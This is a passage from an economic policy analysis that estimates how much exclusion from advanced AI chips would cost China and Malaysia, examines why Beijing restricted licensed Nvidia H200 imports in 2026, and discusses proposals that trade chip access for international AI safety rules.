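| Highest yearly cost of joining that the penalty outweighs | $5 billion | $160 billion |
| As a share of China's GDP | 0.03% | 0.8% |

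The result is 29 times higher in the high case than in the low one. The price of chips accounts for a factor of 5, and doubt about whether the coalition will keep its word accounts for a factor of 4.5.

The values of *D* come from prices at which some smuggled chips were already reaching buyers, so a complete cut-off would cost more. But the chips that get through go to the buyers who value them most. If the demand line is straight, these errors cancel in the low case but not in the high case, because a tighter embargo would raise prices further there. The limit in the high case would be about $205 billion.

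These sums also leave out the loss of strategic power. If Beijing would pay another $100 billion a year to avoid that loss, the limit would rise to about $240 billion in the high case, but only to $19 billion in the low case. The low figure stays small because a government that doubts the coalition discounts the strategic penalty as heavily as the economic one.

Malaysia has an extra reason to hesitate, because if China stayed out, joining would mean giving up Chinese customers. On the earlier figures, data centres would bring Malaysia about 16 billion ringgit a year from Chinese customers and the same from everyone else. In the low case, the penalty for staying out is only 2.2 billion ringgit, and Malaysia could expect to keep Chinese business worth 9.3 billion. It would therefore stay out even if the rules cost it nothing else. In the high case, the penalty is 13 billion ringgit, and the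 Chinese business it could expect to keep is worth only 2.3 billion. Malaysia would then accept rules costing up to 10.6 billion ringgit, or 0.5 percent of its GDP.

The cost of joining an agreement depends on its rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a demanding version in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. The inspectors' salaries would be tiny relative to China's GDP, and its government would worry far more about what the inspectors might learn about its military work.

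Other rules would cause delays. Suppose that exclusion adds six months to China's lag, and that the coalition's safety tests delay every new model. Both joining and exclusion would then mean a delay, so the comparison no longer depends on how much AI adds to growth. China would accept a delay of up to 0.14 × 6 ≈ 0.8 months in the low case and 0.81 × 6 ≈ 4.9 months in the high case. A government that expects AI to transform its economy might therefore pay almost any sum for chips and still reject a rule that delayed its models by a year.

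### Three paths over time

The penalty may change a lot while a government decides whether to join. The next table starts with the same six-month lag and assumes that AI adds one percentage point to yearly growth, which makes the initial loss 0.5 percent of income. It also assumes that the embargo doesn't leak and that the coalition keeps its word.

| Path | What produces it | Extra lag after 3 years | Extra lag after 5 years | Income lost in year 5 |
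|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | The leader's methods become six times as efficient each year, the excluded state's four times | 10.5 months | 13.5 months | 1.1% |
| Level | Compute and methods improve equally fast on both sides | 6 months | 6 months | 0.5% |
| Fading | The excluded state's compute grows 38 percent a year faster than the leader's | 2.4 months | none | none |

The penalty can grow for reasons other than slower progress in methods. McGuire expects China's shortage to worsen because its chip production is rising linearly while demand for compute grows exponentially. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any single year before 2028 or 2029. The penalty would also grow if AI sped up the leader's research, or if the economy came to depend on AI for more of its work.

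The loss can change even if the lag stays at six months. If AI's contribution to growth rose from one percentage point to two, the same lag would cost twice as much.

The penalty would fade only if Chinese chips caught up. In Epoch AI's fastest projection, Huawei's output roughly doubles every year from 2026 to 2030, but Nvidia's also roughly doubles each year to 2028. If Nvidia kept up that pace, Huawei would stay about as far behind as it is now.

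The penalty can also shrink without better chips, if the state's needs stop growing and better methods let it get the models it wants from the chips it has. The penalty might therefore shrink in a country's offices, which use AI for clerical work, while growing in its intelligence services, which need to find software flaws before rivals do.

These paths affect when a state joins and whether it stays. If the rules cost 0.4 percent of GDP a year, a state on the fading path would gain by joining at first but would rather leave after about a year. If they cost 0.8 percent, a state on the growing path would stay out at first and then want to join after about two and a half years. A coalition that expected this could wait for the state to join, though China might use those years to build up its chip industry.

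### China's refusal of permitted chips

China has had several chances to buy American chips without accepting any AI rules, and it has turned down most of them. Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's results, describes the requirement as leverage in the tariff dispute. When Washington approved H20 sales again that August, Beijing restricted them.

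China received the H200 in much the same way. Washington made licences possible in January 2026, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing kept the chips out until July, when it told several companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could buy limited numbers. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference.

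Few H200s arrived even then. In mid-July an American commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent had their first deliveries by late August. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Most of those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware). If all ten companies had the same allowance, Beijing was prepared to admit less than a fifth of the chips Washington had licensed.

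On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Caixin describes Nvidia's new management as much more cautious about the Chinese market than Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before. Washington's policy still permits H200 sales case by case, but Beijing has approved few imports.

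Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data-centre products worldwide. At its official Chinese price in January, roughly $27,500 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy about 87,000 chips. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would cost $16.5 billion at that price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or Reuters' two sources put the number too high.

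Meanwhile, the price inside China kept rising. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer for more than 6 million yuan, or about $890,000, three times as much as a year earlier. That is four times Nvidia's official price, for a chip that Washington was willing to license. If the 600,000 chips had entered the mainland and the price had fallen steadily to the official one, buyers would have gained

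*½ × ($890,000 − $220,000) ÷ 8 × 600,000 ≈ $25 billion*

Beijing gave up that gain by choice. Unless officials distrusted the market price, they must have thought that keeping the chips out was worth about as much. A coalition offering chips would be asking Beijing to abandon the same policy, so China's cost of joining should include a similar sum. In the low case, the penalty can outweigh only $5 billion in costs, which is less than that sum, so China would stay out even if the rules themselves cost it nothing. In the high case, after subtracting that sum, the penalty could still outweigh about $135 billion in costs from the rules.

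The $25 billion figure is rough because it is based on one asking price and a disputed number of chips. A member with free access would also import far more than 600,000 chips. This would increase its dependence, but a reliable guarantee of supply would make that dependence less dangerous.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

In December 2025, McGuire wrote that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win better chips. Washington did approve the H200 four months after the H20, though the refusal may not have been the reason. The tactic explains Beijing's behaviour in 2026 less well, because Beijing also held back the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. By November Beijing had won nothing better, and Washington was tightening its controls.

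Protecting domestic chipmakers fits the 2026 approvals better. Beijing allowed H200s mainly for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved as much inference as it could for domestic chips. Analysts told Feng that the limited imports would ease the training bottleneck while Chinese companies developed better chips. But Huawei said in September that it could not meet demand, so it could probably have sold everything it made even if China had imported more H200s. Beijing may have been protecting Huawei's software more than its sales, because developers with plenty of Nvidia chips have little reason to improve that software.

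Reuters attributes the restrictions to concern about dependence on American technology. That concern looked reasonable in November, when Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments only about three months after the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. However, those two companies and Alibaba have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The combined list price of these cards is above $35 billion. If Beijing lets the companies take delivery, fear of dependence cannot fully explain the restrictions.

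Officials may also have underestimated how much the shortage was costing. In the case of the H20, McGuire thought this far less likely than bargaining. The July approvals suggest that officials knew where the shortage was worst, but they approved only small numbers while prices tripled. They may have attributed the increase to speculation, which was partly responsible.

Protection of domestic chipmakers and fear of dependence seem to explain most of what Beijing did in 2026, while bargaining may have mattered more in 2025. Beijing's motive matters to a coalition because it affects what might change Beijing's position. If Beijing is bargaining, it should accept once the offer includes Blackwell chips. If it has underestimated the loss, a long shortage might change its mind. If it fears dependence, it would need to believe that supplies would last. If it is protecting Huawei, it might refuse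 any offer large enough to matter.

Past denial makes a guarantee of chips harder for Beijing to believe. In the high case, if Beijing put the chance that members receive chips at 60 percent instead of 95, the penalty would fall from $160 billion to $98 billion. Four years of controls have also given Chinese companies reasons to buy and improve domestic chips, which reduces the loss from a future cut-off.

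A coalition that proves it will cut off outsiders may make members wonder whether it will cut them off too. It could reassure them by agreeing in advance on the only grounds for stopping chip deliveries, and by letting an independent body decide whether a member had broken the rules. Delivering several years' worth of chips at once would be more convincing, but a member could then leave with the chips.

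### Proposals that trade chips for rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain of this kind, named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to common safety standards and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer states. They would also use export controls and other measures to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. An international body would inspect members for compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, and members would review one another. The coalition could expel a state that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips and AI software.

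O'Keefe puts no figure on the penalty but assumes that it would be large, because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. For poorer states, the proposal relies heavily on rewards, which could include subsidised access to models, computing power reserved for running them, and cash. If these rewards are worth *B* a year and arrive with the same probability as the chips, the inequality becomes

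*D × (1 − x) × (h + r − 1) + r × B > C*

A country with few data centres has a small *D*, so most of its incentive to join would have to come from *B*. O'Keefe notes that a state might collect the benefits and then leave with the chips and models. This risk is greatest on the fading path, where membership becomes less attractive each year. Benefits that stop when a member leaves, such as access to models running in another country, would be safer for the coalition than shipments of chips.

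China is the other weak point. O'Keefe writes that the arrangement would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside. China is still far from that, since it makes perhaps a quarter of the compute it would want. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. If it were, the threat of exclusion could not influence China, which would be excluded whatever rules it accepted.

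American policy has since moved towards separate deals with individual countries. When the Trump administration was preparing to repeal the three-group chip rule in May 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed using chips as leverage in such deals. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). This suggests that states value a place in the American AI supply chain, but it is little evidence of how large a penalty would be needed to make them accept burdensome limits on their own AI.

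Phillips-Robins argues in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that American rules should protect America's lead in total compute instead of keeping China one generation of chips behind. A coalition could adapt this idea by offering China a fixed quantity of good chips. If demand is linear, half of the missing chips would provide three-quarters of their total value, because they would go to the most valuable uses. A ration could therefore keep much of the economic incentive to join while preserving most of the members' lead. The incentive would be weaker for a government that cared mainly about relative power.

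Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that the United States would not need a bargain with China. If export controls and strong security around American models kept other states from developing frontier AI, Washington could regulate it through domestic law, at least in the short term. This assumes that the embargo leaks very little and that other states stay far behind. If they were only slightly behind, they could soon build the systems that worried the coalition, and the penalty for staying out might be too small to make them join. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better algorithms make agreements harder to verify.

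China may accept some rules without any offer of chips. *C* includes the benefits of the rules as well as their burdens, so it can be negative for rules that a government already wants. Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House in September 2026 while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two leaders agreed on that visit to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Their talks in May had ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

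On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Washington had tightened its chip restrictions only days before, so Beijing evidently didn't insist on better access to chips in return for agreeing. It might well insist on this if the guardrails came to include foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres or limits on training.
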